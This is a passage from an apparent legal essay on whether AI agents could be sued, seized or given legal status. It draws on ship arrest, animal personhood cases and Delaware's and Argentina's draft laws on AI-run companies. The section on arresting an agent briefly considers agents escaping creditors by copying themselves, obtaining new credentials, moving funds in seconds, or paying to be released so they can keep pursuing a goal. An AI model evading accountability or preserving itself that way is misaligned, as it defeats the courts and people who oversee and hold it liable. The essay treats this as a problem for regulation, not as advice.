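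That rule is separate from the limit on liability, but a similar rule could matter just as much for AI agents, because much of the harm they do is financial. If an agent negligently crashed a payment company's servers, a shop that lost a week's sales might have no claim, even if the agent were easy to seize.

### Registers and insurance

Maritime law relies on registration and identification as well as arrest. A trading ship normally has a flag state, whose register records its owner and mortgages, so a buyer can check them. In the *Cape Moreton* sale, for example, the Liberian register listed a $6.75 million mortgage from 1998, which Freya had to clear before the ship could move to the Hong Kong register. Larger ships also carry a permanent identification number from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, so a creditor can still recognise a ship after its name,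 flag or owner changes.

International conventions make insurance compulsory for some of the worst risks. In countries that have joined them, a ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must be insured against oil pollution, and any ship above 1,000 gross tonnage must be insured against spills of its own fuel. The victim can sue the insurer directly, which helps if the owner has vanished or the ship has sunk. Insurers can usually rely on the same limits on liability as owners. The best argument for these limits is that an insurer can set a price for a risk with a known maximum. But a limit helps victims only if it is high enough and the owner has to carry insurance up to that amount.

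### Arresting an AI agent

Leibo and colleagues suggest that after a judgment against an AI agent, a court could seize its operating capital or "arrest" its core software. A ship suits this treatment because there is only one of it, it is valuable, and it has to come into port. An agent may have none of these features, so a supplier owed $50,000 by an agent without a known owner might find nothing to seize.

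The agent's money is the best target. If the agent has $20,000 in a bank account, a court can order the bank to freeze the account, and the supplier gets $20,000. Cryptocurrency is harder to seize because moving it normally requires a secret key, although the companies behind some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them. In either case the supplier would have to act before the agent moved the money, which the agent can do in seconds, whereas a ship needs weeks to cross an ocean.

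The agent probably also rents computing power from a cloud company. Suspending its account would stop it from running there, but the supplier might get nothing, because prepaid credit is often neither refundable nor transferable. A court could also block the agent's credentials, such as passwords and access keys, but it could hardly auction them, since the buyer would be able to impersonate the agent and the issuer could cancel them anyway. An online shop's account with years of good reviews might be worth something if the marketplace allowed a transfer.

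The model's weights are usually worth little to the supplier, though they may have cost a lot to train. If the model is proprietary, the weights belong to its developer, who owes the supplier nothing. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, anyone can download the same file for free, so nobody would bid for it. Weights trained further for a specialised job might fetch a price, but seizing one copy wouldn't stop another from running.

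Most of these seizures would therefore stop the agent without paying the supplier. Seizing a ship often leads to payment because its owner wants it back and posts security. That can work with an agent whose owner depends on it, but it works badly with an agent that has no owner, the case Leibo and colleagues most want to solve. Such an agent might pay to be released if it had money elsewhere and needed to keep running to reach its goal, but a creditor can't count on that.

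Leibo and colleagues recognise that agents could escape by copying themselves and obtaining new credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", a new company that takes over a failed one's business but not its debts. They consider giving each agent a lasting identity, recording which agents created it, and requiring it to put up money that it would forfeit for misconduct. The few companies that provide the underlying models could refuse service to an agent without valid registration. Those companies would then do for agents roughly what ports do for ships. An agent running an open-weight model on private hardware would not need those companies, though it would still need to deal with banks and suppliers that might check the register.

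They also propose letting a court seize the agent's registered title, which is its right to operate in the economy. The title would be valuable if registrations were scarce and transferable, as taxi licences have been in some cities. If a new registration cost $50, nobody would pay much more for an existing one. If registration required a $100,000 deposit, the supplier could collect the full $50,000, but the money would come from the deposit. Leibo and colleagues call such a deposit, or equivalent insurance, a "digital peculium", after the fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for an enslaved person's business. The owner's liability for that business was limited to the value of the fund.

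Lawmakers needn't copy that limit, and doing so would be dangerous. A shipowner who abandons a ship to creditors gives up something worth millions, but a firm could abandon an agent with $500 in its account and start another the same afternoon. American maritime law lets a repairer choose between suing the ship and suing its owner, as the US Supreme Court (1919) noted. A similar choice for agents would give the supplier an extra source of payment without releasing the owner from liability.

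The ship is also an awkward precedent for anyone who thinks independent operation should ground legal status. Story and his colleagues relied on the victims' need for compensation and on the ship's value as security, neither of which depends on how well the ship can decide. If a barge with no engine or crew broke loose through its owner's carelessness and damaged a pier, the pier's owner could have it arrested just as she could a ship steered by AI. One could reply that an AI agent fits the American doctrine better than a ship does, since it chooses its own actions and judges would not have to imagine a crew animating it, but the ability to choose is irrelevant to both of the judges' reasons.

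## What do the animal cases show about autonomy as a ground for rights?

Courts treated Salomon's company as a person and colliding ships as defendants without asking whether either could make its own decisions. By contrast, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American non-profit, has argued in court that chimpanzees and elephants should be legal persons because they are autonomous. Its lawsuits are probably the closest courts have come to testing whether acting independently can justify legal status. By January 2025, it had lost all its petitions for an animal's release.

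### Practical autonomy and habeas corpus

The theory behind the lawsuits came from the organisation's founder, the lawyer Steven Wise. His *An Argument for the Basic Legal Rights of Farmed Animals* (2008) attributes "practical autonomy" to any being that can want something, can act intentionally to get it, and has enough sense of itself to understand, even dimly, that it is the one wanting and trying.

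Wise deliberately set a low standard for practical autonomy, which people can meet even if they can't evaluate their choices well. Wise thought most judges already regarded this much autonomy as enough for a human being's basic liberties, and argued that they should therefore give the same liberties to any other animal that has it. An animal that fell short might get more limited liberties, just as a severely disabled adult may be free to move around an institution but not to leave it. Wise also argued from equality that, because infants have a right to bodily integrity although they lack autonomy, it is unfair to deny every right to a chimpanzee with a complex mind.

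Wise decided which animals qualify by looking at how closely their behaviour resembles ours and how closely they are related to us. Chimpanzees do well on both measures. An AI agent has no biological relationship to us, and its behaviour is weaker evidence than a chimpanzee's because a language model learns from human writing, so it may sound as if it wants something whether or not it does.

Wise wrote that consciousness and sentience were "implicit" in practical autonomy. An AI purchasing agent that compares suppliers and changes its plan when a price rises behaves like something with a goal, but on Wise's definition it wouldn't have practical autonomy unless it could also feel.

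The organisation chose to make its case through habeas corpus, a court order that requires a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. In New York the writ comes from the common law, which judges develop case by case, so they could in principle extend it without a new statute. Someone else can apply on the prisoner's behalf, and judges had already granted the writ to people whom the law otherwise treated as property. In 1772 an English court used it to free James Somerset, an enslaved man held on a ship in the Thames, and New York's courts later freed eight enslaved people in the *Lemmon* case.

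In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, Wise recounts that the organisation began filing petitions for chimpanzees in New York in late 2013, with expert affidavits on how the animals think. It didn't accuse their owners of breaking any animal welfare law. That kept the cases focused on whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty, but the organisation therefore had to ask judges to rule a confinement unlawful even though it complied with every statute.

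### The duty argument

The first appeal to produce a full ruling concerned Tommy, a chimpanzee living on his owners' property in Gloversville, New York. The experts described chimpanzees as self-aware, autonomous and able to determine their own behaviour. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Peters (2014) wrote for a unanimous five-judge panel that refused the writ.

The panel didn't dispute what the experts said about chimpanzees' minds. It reasoned that society grants rights in exchange for its members' agreement, express or implied, to accept responsibilities. Because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties or be held legally accountable for their actions, the panel concluded that it would be inappropriate to give them the right to liberty. Companies, by contrast, can be legal persons because they bear duties.

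Peters relied partly on *Black's Law Dictionary* to link personhood to duties. The dictionary quoted the legal theorist John Salmond as defining a person as any being that the law regards as capable of "rights and duties". The organisation's lawyers later checked Salmond's book and found that he had written "rights or duties", and the dictionary's editor agreed to correct the quotation. Under Salmond's actual wording, a chimpanzee with one right and no duties could be a person.

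Infants can't bear duties either. Peters answered this objection in a footnote, writing that human beings are collectively able to bear legal responsibility, even if some individuals are not. This accounts for infants' rights, but it doesn't explain why an individual should get credit for what other members of its species can do. In 2018, New York's highest court refused to hear a further appeal for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with the refusal but questioned the lower courts' reasoning, writing that nobody would think it improper to seek habeas corpus for a baby or for a parent with dementia.

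Because of this objection, the duty argument fails as a general condition for having rights, but lower courts still had to follow the argument. In 2015 a Manhattan trial judge held that *Lavery* required her to refuse a petition for Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees at a state university on Long Island.

### Elephants in two high courts

The organisation's best-known client was Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. She was the first elephant to recognise herself in a mirror. Two other elephants had attacked her companion Grumpy and injured her so badly that the zoo put Grumpy down. Happy had lived apart from other elephants since another companion died in 2006. In 2018 the organisation petitioned to have her moved to a sanctuary.

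Its experts included Joyce Poole, who had studied elephants in the field for over 40 years. Poole defined autonomy as self-determined behaviour that comes from an internal cognitive process nobody can observe directly, rather than from reflex. She cited elephants that stand guard over their dead and help injured companions to walk. The zoo replied with evidence that Happy was healthy, knew her keepers and might suffer from a move. The trial judge found that Happy was an intelligent, autonomous being and "more than just a legal thing", but said that precedent required the petition's dismissal.

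The New York Court of Appeals decided *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny* in June 2022, upholding the dismissal by five votes to two. Chief Judge DiFiore wrote for the majority that an animal's autonomy, intelligence and emotions do not decide whether it can have a writ of habeas corpus. She wrote that the writ protects human beings "because they are humans" with liberty rights that the law recognises. The majority also repeated the duty argument from *Lavery*. It rejected the comparison with companies because humans act through them, they bear duties, and courts won't grant them habeas corpus anyway, since nobody can hold a company in custody. The majority added that the organisation was not really asking for liberty, because it wanted to move Happy from one enclosure to another.

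Judge Jenny Rivera, who dissented, called the first of these reasons "question begging in its purest form". Justia Verdict's *New York's High Court Rejects a Habeas Corpus Petition* (2022) also called the majority's reasoning "largely circular". The criticism is fair. The majority accurately described who has had the writ in the past, but the organisation was asking whether the writ should go further, and past practice alone cannot answer that.

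The majority had a better argument about the principle's limits. DiFiore wrote that Rivera had left "autonomy" undefined and that the word could reasonably cover a vast number of species. If elephants qualified, a judge would soon have to consider dolphins, dogs, pigs and chickens, and farmers and medical researchers would have to defend themselves in court. Poole had supplied a definition, but it makes the problem worse because a great many animals do more than respond by reflex.

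The dissenters tried to exclude farm animals and pets by arguing that centuries of breeding had suited them to life with humans. This is a weak answer because domestication may show that a pig tolerates confinement better than an elephant does, but not that the pig is less autonomous. Judge Rowan Wilson, the other dissenter, replied more convincingly that judges limit broad principles all the time. A hearing for one elephant wouldn't free the rest. He pointed out that Somerset's release did not set off a rush of petitions, although thousands of people in England were enslaved.

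The two dissenters also relied on different grounds. Rivera based the right to liberty on autonomy. She reasoned that if humans without full legal rights could use the writ, so could "any other autonomous being, regardless of species". In her view, legislators could add to that right but not take it away, and she would have ordered Happy's transfer at once. Wilson thought it irrelevant whether Happy was a person. He would have sent the case back for a hearing at which a judge weighed the harm of her confinement against its value to the zoo and to society. He thought that value was slight because the zoo had already decided to end its elephant programme.

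Justia Verdict suggested that the dissents might mark a turning point, because two judges of a respected court had taken animal rights seriously. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Five Highlights of the Happy the Elephant Dissents* notes that Wilson has since become the court's chief judge. But the next high court to consider the argument was not persuaded.

*Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025) concerned Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, five elderly African elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. Seven biologists gave evidence about elephants' intelligence and the harm that captivity does to them. On a motion to dismiss, the trial judge had to assume that this evidence was true. He accepted on that basis that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary, but still dismissed the petition. All six justices who heard the appeal in the Colorado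 Supreme Court agreed with him.

The Colorado justices relied mainly on the wording of a statute, which, unlike the law in New York, defines who can seek habeas corpus as "any person". They took this to mean human beings and thought that legislators who wanted to include animals would have said so. They also rejected the argument from autonomy directly, holding that habeas protection comes from being a person and not from passing "some type of autonomous capacity test".

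The Colorado Supreme Court quoted the state's general definition of "person", but that definition also covers corporations, limited liability companies and any "other legal entity", so it can't by itself show that the word means only human beings. A company managed by an AI agent would be a person under that definition, whatever the agent was like, although the company presumably still couldn't get habeas corpus.

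### Whales and a monkey

The habeas cases were about whether an animal has a right to liberty. Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dealt with whether an animal can bring a claim under an existing statute, and autonomy was not a factor in either.

In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a self-appointed lawyer sued in the name of all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins over the US Navy's use of powerful low-frequency sonar. The constitutional rule on standing requires an injury, but the judges noted that the Constitution doesn't limit claimants to humans. Congress already lets companies and ships take part in lawsuits in their own names, and the judges saw no constitutional reason it couldn't let animals do the same.

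The whales still lost, because Congress hadn't given animals the right to sue. The environmental statutes they relied on gave that right to "persons", and the statutes' definitions did not mention animals. The court said that if Congress had meant to take such an extraordinary step, it should have said so plainly. The same court had remarked in 1988 that an endangered Hawaiian bird had legal status, but it now dismissed that remark as a "rhetorical flourish".

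*Naruto v. Slater* (2018) began when a crested macaque in Indonesia took photographs of himself with photographer David Slater's camera. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals sued Slater for copyright infringement on the monkey's behalf. Two of the three judges held that *Cetacean Community* obliged them to accept that the Constitution allowed the claim, though they thought that precedent was wrong and urged their court to reconsider it. The claim still failed because the Copyright Act doesn't expressly let animals sue, and its references to an author's children and widow suggest that Congress had humans in mind. The third judge would have dismissed the case earlier, reasoning that nobody can sue as an animal's representative unless Congress authorizes it.

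The majority also criticised the animal rights group, which had settled its own dispute with Slater while the appeal was pending and seemed to be using the monkey for its own purposes. An AI agent's owner could similarly bring a claim in the agent's name to serve the owner's interests.

The Colorado Supreme Court borrowed from *Cetacean Community* and described its own case as one about standing, since a claimant in Colorado needs an injury to a legally protected interest. That makes the two kinds of case look more alike than they are, because Congress could let dolphins sue to enforce an environmental statute without giving them a right to leave an aquarium.

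### Two apes and a river

Animals have had more success in court in some other countries, though usually for reasons unrelated to autonomy. In December 2014, the same month as the *Lavery* ruling, an Argentine criminal court described Sandra, an orangutan in the Buenos Aires zoo, as a subject of rights. In October 2015 a city judge, Elena Liberatori, called her a "non-human person" and ordered the city to provide her with suitable conditions. Liberatori stressed that Sandra was a sentient being and that Argentine law already treated animals as victims of cruelty. Sandra moved to a sanctuary in Florida in 2019.

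Cecilia, a chimpanzee at the zoo in Mendoza, was alone after her companions died. In November 2016, a local judge granted a habeas corpus petition for her and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. The judge mentioned the mental abilities of great apes but relied heavily on the community's constitutional right to a healthy environment and to the preservation of its natural heritage. On that reasoning, the people of Mendoza also had an interest in Cecilia's welfare.

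Wilson's dissent in Happy's case cites Cecilia's victory along with several others. In 2020, for example, a court in Islamabad ordered a zoo to send an elephant to a sanctuary, reasoning that an animal is a sentient being that can feel pain or joy and has a right to live in surroundings that meet its needs. But some of these precedents haven't lasted. Colombia's Supreme Court granted habeas corpus to a bear in July 2017, but a different chamber of the same court overturned the decision within weeks, and the country's Constitutional Court ruled against the bear in 2020.

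New Zealand's Whanganui River has a more secure status because Parliament granted it. The Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017, part of a settlement between the Crown and the Māori people of the river, gives the river all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. Since a river can't exercise any of them, the act appoints two people to do so in the river's name, one nominated by the Crown and the other by the tribes with interests in the river. The Crown also paid NZ$30 million into a fund for the river's health.

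The river would fail every test that the American judges discussed. Leibo and colleagues explain that in Māori legal thought the river has already done its part, because as an ancestor it shaped the lives and identity of the people, who owe it care in return. This is also a bargain of a sort, though it might seem strange to lawyers who think in terms of the *Lavery* bargain. More importantly, human guardians can carry out a legal person's duties, so a legislature doesn't need to limit personhood to things that can carry out their own.

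### How an AI agent would compare

An AI agent might look like a better candidate for rights than Tommy on the duty argument. If a court ordered a firm's AI purchasing agent to stop buying from a supplier, the agent could read the order, cancel the next delivery and record what it did. No chimpanzee could do any of these things. Peters described the ability to bear legal responsibility as unique to humans, and a lawyer for the agent could argue that this was no longer true.

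But Peters also required that a right-holder be able to answer in law for its actions, and an agent that can follow a rule can't necessarily answer for breaking it. If the purchasing agent ignored the order and harmed a competitor, it would need its own assets to pay for the loss. The opinion also quotes the view that rights depend on moral agency, which presumably takes more than following instructions. Even meeting all these conditions would only remove an objection, because *Lavery* held that a being without duties shouldn't have the right to liberty, without holding that the ability to bear duties is enough to have it. The later rulings gave more weight to being human or to the word "person" in a statute, and the agent would lose on either ground.

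The strongest argument for animal rights, that animals can suffer, would also not apply to an agent without sentience. Wilson quoted the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's question about animals, "Can they suffer?", and answered that they can and do. Wilson's test weighs the harm that confinement does to the captive against its value to everyone else. If an agent feels nothing, keeping it on one server or deleting it does it no harm of the kind Wilson described, so even a slight benefit to its owner would outweigh its claim.

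Rivera's opinion seems more promising for an AI agent, since "any other autonomous being" could include software. Poole's definition of autonomy might also include an agent, because its plans come from an internal process that is hard to observe and is more than a reflex. But Rivera also stressed that Happy was a sentient being who "feels and understands", and she based the right to be free on the sanctity of the body. No judge in these cases argued that autonomy without feeling would be enough.

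The dissenters would have excluded dogs and cows because breeding had suited them to living under human control. The same reasoning would exclude nearly all AI agents, even those with feelings, because developers train them to work within limits and do what users ask. A developer could ensure that an agent was excluded by training it to accept confinement.

Supporters of the agent have two replies. The first is that nobody can be sure it feels nothing. Forrest thinks that if people can't tell whether an AI is sentient, the "ethical tie" should go to the AI, and Wise argued for similar caution with animals whose abilities are uncertain. But this reply relies on the agent's possible sentience rather than its independence.

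The other reply is that most proposals for AI agents don't include a right to liberty. They would let an agent hold money, make contracts and answer for harm, which the animal cases barely address. A legislature could refuse an agent habeas corpus and still make it pay its debts, as companies must. This seems right, and it means the animals' defeats don't rule out a limited status for AI agents. But it also gives up the argument that an agent deserves a status because it is autonomous, and justifies the status by its usefulness to someone else.

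For that purpose, the Whanganui River is a better precedent than either elephant case, but its form of guardianship would have to be adapted for an AI agent. The river's guardians speak for something that can't speak or act, while an agent would keep making its own decisions. If its guardian could only speak for it in court, nobody would be stopping it from doing harm. A guardian who could overrule the agent and switch it off, and who was liable for what it did, would have a reason to watch it closely, but she would be in much the same position as an owner.

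## Which legislatures would create AI-run companies, and which forbid AI personhood?

A draft bill in Delaware would create a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. Its sole owner would oversee the agent and could replace it or switch it off, but usually wouldn't have to pay for what it did. Argentina's government has proposed a company law that would also allow businesses run by AI. At least three US states have passed laws against treating AI as a person.

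### Delaware's agent, company and member

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a 36-page text dated 2 June 2026 that leaves the sponsor's name blank. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it yet. A state representative told Spotlight Delaware that lawmakers would not consider it until 2027. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass, because it imposes a tax.

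Half of the draft creates the AIC, and the rest sets up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can exempt participants from particular rules. For now, nobody could form an AIC outside the trial.

The draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts to achieve "specific, predetermined goals" without "routine human supervision or intervention". This is almost exactly what independent operation means, so Delaware would be putting that property into a statute. But the draft doesn't explain how much supervision counts as routine or require any official to measure it. A court may dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for 30 days, so a creditor could argue for dissolution because the owner's staff had supervised the software too closely for it to count as an agent.

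The legal person is the AIC, which can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The agent's independence qualifies it to manage and legally represent the AIC, but does not qualify it for rights. Like Salomon's boot company, the AIC comes into existence when somebody files the right document, although a committee has to approve the application first.

Every AIC must have exactly one owner, called the member. The AIC half of the draft allows the member to be a human being or a Delaware business entity, but the sandbox half allows only entities, so during the trial the member would always be a company or something similar, often with limited liability of its own. If the member dissolves or goes bankrupt, it stops being the member, and an AIC without a member must close. This rule excludes the simplest version of Bayern's memberless company, and it leaves the draft with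 no provision for orphaned agents, where the case for a new legal status is strongest.

Only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights. If a supplier cheated the AIC, the agent could collect evidence and recommend a claim, but the member would have to bring it. But John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits.

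### Knowledge, intent and records

Courts often need to know what a defendant knew or intended, which is difficult when software made the decision. The draft would therefore have courts presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. Courts would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human being could have foreseen.

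If an AIC sold a pump that the manufacturer had recalled two years earlier, and the recall notice was in the agent's training data, a court would presume that the AIC knew about the recall. The AIC would have to prove otherwise, and showing that no human at the company had heard of the recall would not be enough. The presumption about intent would help in a case like New York Central's if an agent, not an employee, had arranged the rebates, at least in claims under Delaware law.

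The presumption about knowledge may go too far, because a model trained on much of the internet can derive many facts that it would never connect with the transaction at hand. Still, the burden falls on the side that chose the agent and can examine it. The presumptions cover the agent and the AIC but not the member, so a claimant seeking the member's money would still have to prove what the member knew.

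The agent must also document every action in a signed record, which can be electronic. The participant must keep the test's business records for at least two years after its participation ends, and the draft counts all of the agent's inputs and outputs as records. These records would help someone like Luna's unpaid candle maker, provided a court orders the AIC to produce them.

### Who owes the other $8.5 million?

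The member must put in enough cash, or securities that are almost as good as cash, to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". The AIC meets this test only if it

- can continue as a going concern;
- has sufficient capital for its business;
- can pay its debts as they fall due;
- has total assets greater than its liabilities, including possible future ones, plus a minimum capital amount;
- holds at least that minimum in cash or near-cash.

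Delaware's Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Nor does it require liability insurance.

In return, section 81-303 gives the member a liability shield. The AIC's debts are its own, and the member does not owe them just because it is the member. If the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time, a claimant also can't hold the member liable by arguing only that the AIC was its instrument or agent. The member loses this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, which the draft defines to include violations the wrongdoer should have known about. It also loses protection if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The shield doesn't cover the member's own wrongs, so a member that carelessly gave its agent the wrong safety instructions could still face an ordinary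 negligence claim.

The capital rules and the shield may contradict each other. Suppose an AIC arranges deliveries for chemical wholesalers. It has $1.5 million in cash and no debts, and the Secretary of State has set the minimum at $1 million. Its agent sends two incompatible chemicals to the same depot, where they ignite. The fire spreads to a neighbour's warehouse, and a court orders the AIC to pay the neighbour $10 million. The AIC can pay only $1.5 million, and the neighbour wants the remaining $8.5 million from the member.

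The neighbour would rely on sections 81-402 and 81-403. The member "must make additional capital contributions as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor may enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf. To pay the $10 million debt and keep its $1 million minimum, the AIC needs assets of just over $11 million. It has $1.5 million, so the member owes it about $9.5 million. On this reading, the shield stops the neighbour from collecting the AIC's debt directly from the member, but the duty to contribute is the member's own debt. Under the draft, the member's dissolution doesn't excuse that duty.

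The member would answer that this would remove the shield, because if every large debt of the AIC created an equally large duty to contribute, the member would in effect guarantee everything the AIC owed. Section 81-303 protects the member from the AIC's liabilities "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", which seems to describe the neighbour's claim. The member could add that the AIC passed the capital test on the night of the fire, and that the shield depends on the AIC's capital at the time of the act. The member could also dissolve the AIC. Creditors could then pursue the member only for assets that the AIC had distributed to it, and here there would be none.

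The right to enforce contributions still has a use on the member's reading. If the member had put in only $600,000 at the start, creditors could demand the missing $400,000. They might also demand money to replace ordinary trading losses. The neighbour could reply that the draft makes no such distinction, and that a contribution already owed is one of the AIC's assets, which it must collect when it closes.

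The drafters probably intended the member's reading. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the AIC was "like any limited liability company" in protecting its owners from automatic liability. But the neighbour's reading follows the literal wording of the contribution sections, and a judge could well adopt it. The choice between the readings makes a difference of $8.5 million to the neighbour, so legislators should settle it before they vote, which would take only one added sentence.

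The neighbour can also argue, regardless of this conflict, that the AIC lacked "sufficient capital" for its business. This is a separate part of the test, and $1.5 million may never have been enough for moving dangerous chemicals. If the AIC failed the test on the night of the fire, the member loses its protection against the claim that the AIC was merely its instrument. The neighbour would still have to prove that claim, but would be in a stronger position than Walkovszky, because a shortage of capital would count against the member.

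Even a complete victory might be worth little, because the member would be an entity, and a company with only $2 million couldn't contribute $9.5 million. An applicant has to prove that both it and the AIC are adequately capitalized, but the draft defines "adequately capitalized" only for an AIC, so the committee would have to decide how to apply the term to a parent company.

### How the trial would work

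A committee of ten voting members would decide who takes part. Its members would include the Secretary of State, as chair, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, or their designees. An applicant would describe its business, the risks to the public and its plan for closing the test, and swear that it could shut the agent down. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, which is a short time to judge an unfamiliar system, and nobody could appeal its decision to a court. The Chief Justice's seat is also awkward, because Delaware's Court of Chancery would hear disputes over an AIC's transactions, and appeals from there go to the Chief Justice's own court.

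Applicants could ask for exemptions from state rules and licences, but any agency that enforces a rule could veto an exemption from it. Applicants would remain subject to criminal law, consumer protection law and claims for damages. Two members of the state committee that proposed the bill told Spotlight Delaware that they couldn't foresee which exemptions firms would want.

The tests would be narrower than the publicity suggests, because an AIC could test its business only with other entities, not with individuals. Luna's shop in San Francisco could not operate as an AIC in the trial, since it sells candles to walk-in customers. The restriction keeps consumers out of the contracts, but individuals could still be harmed. Someone living next to the chemical depot, for example, would be as exposed as the warehouse owner.

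Before dealing with another firm, the AIC would have to disclose who its member was, that the test was temporary and when it would end. It would also have to explain that the state did not endorse it, that a liability shield applied and where to complain. By going ahead, the other firm would agree to bring any dispute in the Court of Chancery. These disclosures would help firms check whom they were dealing with, as Lord Herschell expected traders to do, but would not help the neighbour.

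The public would learn much less. An AIC's founding certificate, which names its member and purpose, would be public. But the records that applicants and participants give to the officials running the trial would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and committee members would have to keep them confidential. The committee would have to publish a final report, while interim reports would be optional. A wholesaler considering a contract might therefore be unable to find out that five other firms had already complained about the same agent.

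Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole programme 30 months. The act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless the legislature extended it. Under the rules for closing an AIC, however, some creditors have three years to sue after the AIC publishes a notice. Almost any such period would run past the act's expiry, and no clause in the draft covers what would happen then. The mismatch probably arose because the drafters wrote the company rules to last. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, said she hoped to move those rules from the sandbox into permanent law if the tests went well.

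An AIC can also end early if its member dissolves it, which the member may do at any time. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General may ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve it because it has too little capital, breaks the law or acts outside its purpose. The official in charge of the trial can act faster, by ordering dissolution on reasonable grounds to believe that the participant is about to break the rules. The AIC must then collect its assets, pay its creditors in order of priority and give the member whatever is left. If it is insolvent, Delaware collects the $1,000 annual tax before other creditors are paid.

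### The dispute over the draft

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the fullest public case for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, which Fortune published in July. They argue that autonomous software will make contracts and payments whatever legislators do, so banning it won't work. They say that giving the software a legal form would make its conduct traceable and create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". If the United States doesn't offer such a form, they expect the activity to move offshore or to anonymous networks that no court can reach.

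Both authors have an interest in the proposal. John Nay, who co-wrote the *Science* article on memberless companies with Gervais, is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI tools for legal and regulatory compliance. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework for industry to use AICs, and it posted the Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez article on its website as an announcement of its partnership with the state. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits applicants and would set the minimum capital.

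Delaware also has a financial interest in the proposal. More than two million companies have their legal home there, and their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". This interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't show that the proposal is bad.

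The argument about having someone to sue is weak for the agents that would enter the trial. Each would belong to a Delaware entity that had volunteered, given its contact details and proved that it had money. Plaintiffs can already find that owner under existing law. The chair of the state committee, Patrick Callahan, said that nobody is clearly accountable when AI agents' transactions go wrong, and gave the example of Morgan Stanley letting agents use stock trading platforms. But Morgan Stanley is very easy to find, and it can pay. The argument about moving offshore is also weak, because someone who wants to run an agent anonymously would be unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

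Supporters have a better argument if the alternative to an AIC is an ordinary limited liability company that quietly lets an agent run it. Such a company also shields its owner from liability, but it needn't hold a minimum amount of cash, log the agent's actions or warn its customers, so an AIC would be safer to deal with. It is less clear why a firm would accept these requirements when an ordinary company offers the same kind of protection without them. The main attractions would be the exemptions from state rules and the certainty that an AI agent could lawfully manage the company.

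Critics have focused on the liability shield. In *Alternative Entities*, the corporate law commentator John Jenkins (2026) asked why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He also reported that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the shield would work as intended. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the shield seemed too generous and that nobody had justified it well enough. The criticism of the justification is fair. Zeberkiewicz compared the AIC with other limited companies, but the usual case for limited liability is that it encourages people to invest in businesses they don't run, whereas an AIC has one owner, which chooses the manager and can change its abilities and training.

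On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. Comer asked for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) covered the inquiry four days later. Meyer's office told reporters that it was reviewing the letter. Meyer had been enthusiastic in April, answering "On it!" when the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency.

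### Argentina's automated company

Argentina's proposal has a much shorter AI provision but would apply much more widely. The provision is a single article in a preliminary draft of a new general company law, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades*, which would replace a law from 1972. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June 2026, where it met doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, according to *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026). The bill then stalled. In August the government's allies revived the committee debate, according to *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026).

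Under Article 14 of the preliminary draft, a company is a *Sociedad Automatizada* (automated company) if it pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. It must declare this status in its founding document and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company is liable with its own assets for damage that its algorithms or agents cause to others.

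Argentina's test of independence is whether the business needs human workers, whereas Delaware's is whether anyone routinely supervises the software. Luna's shop would fail Argentina's test, even if Luna made every decision, because it employs people to work the counter. A vending machine business with a simple reordering program might pass if outside contractors filled the machines.

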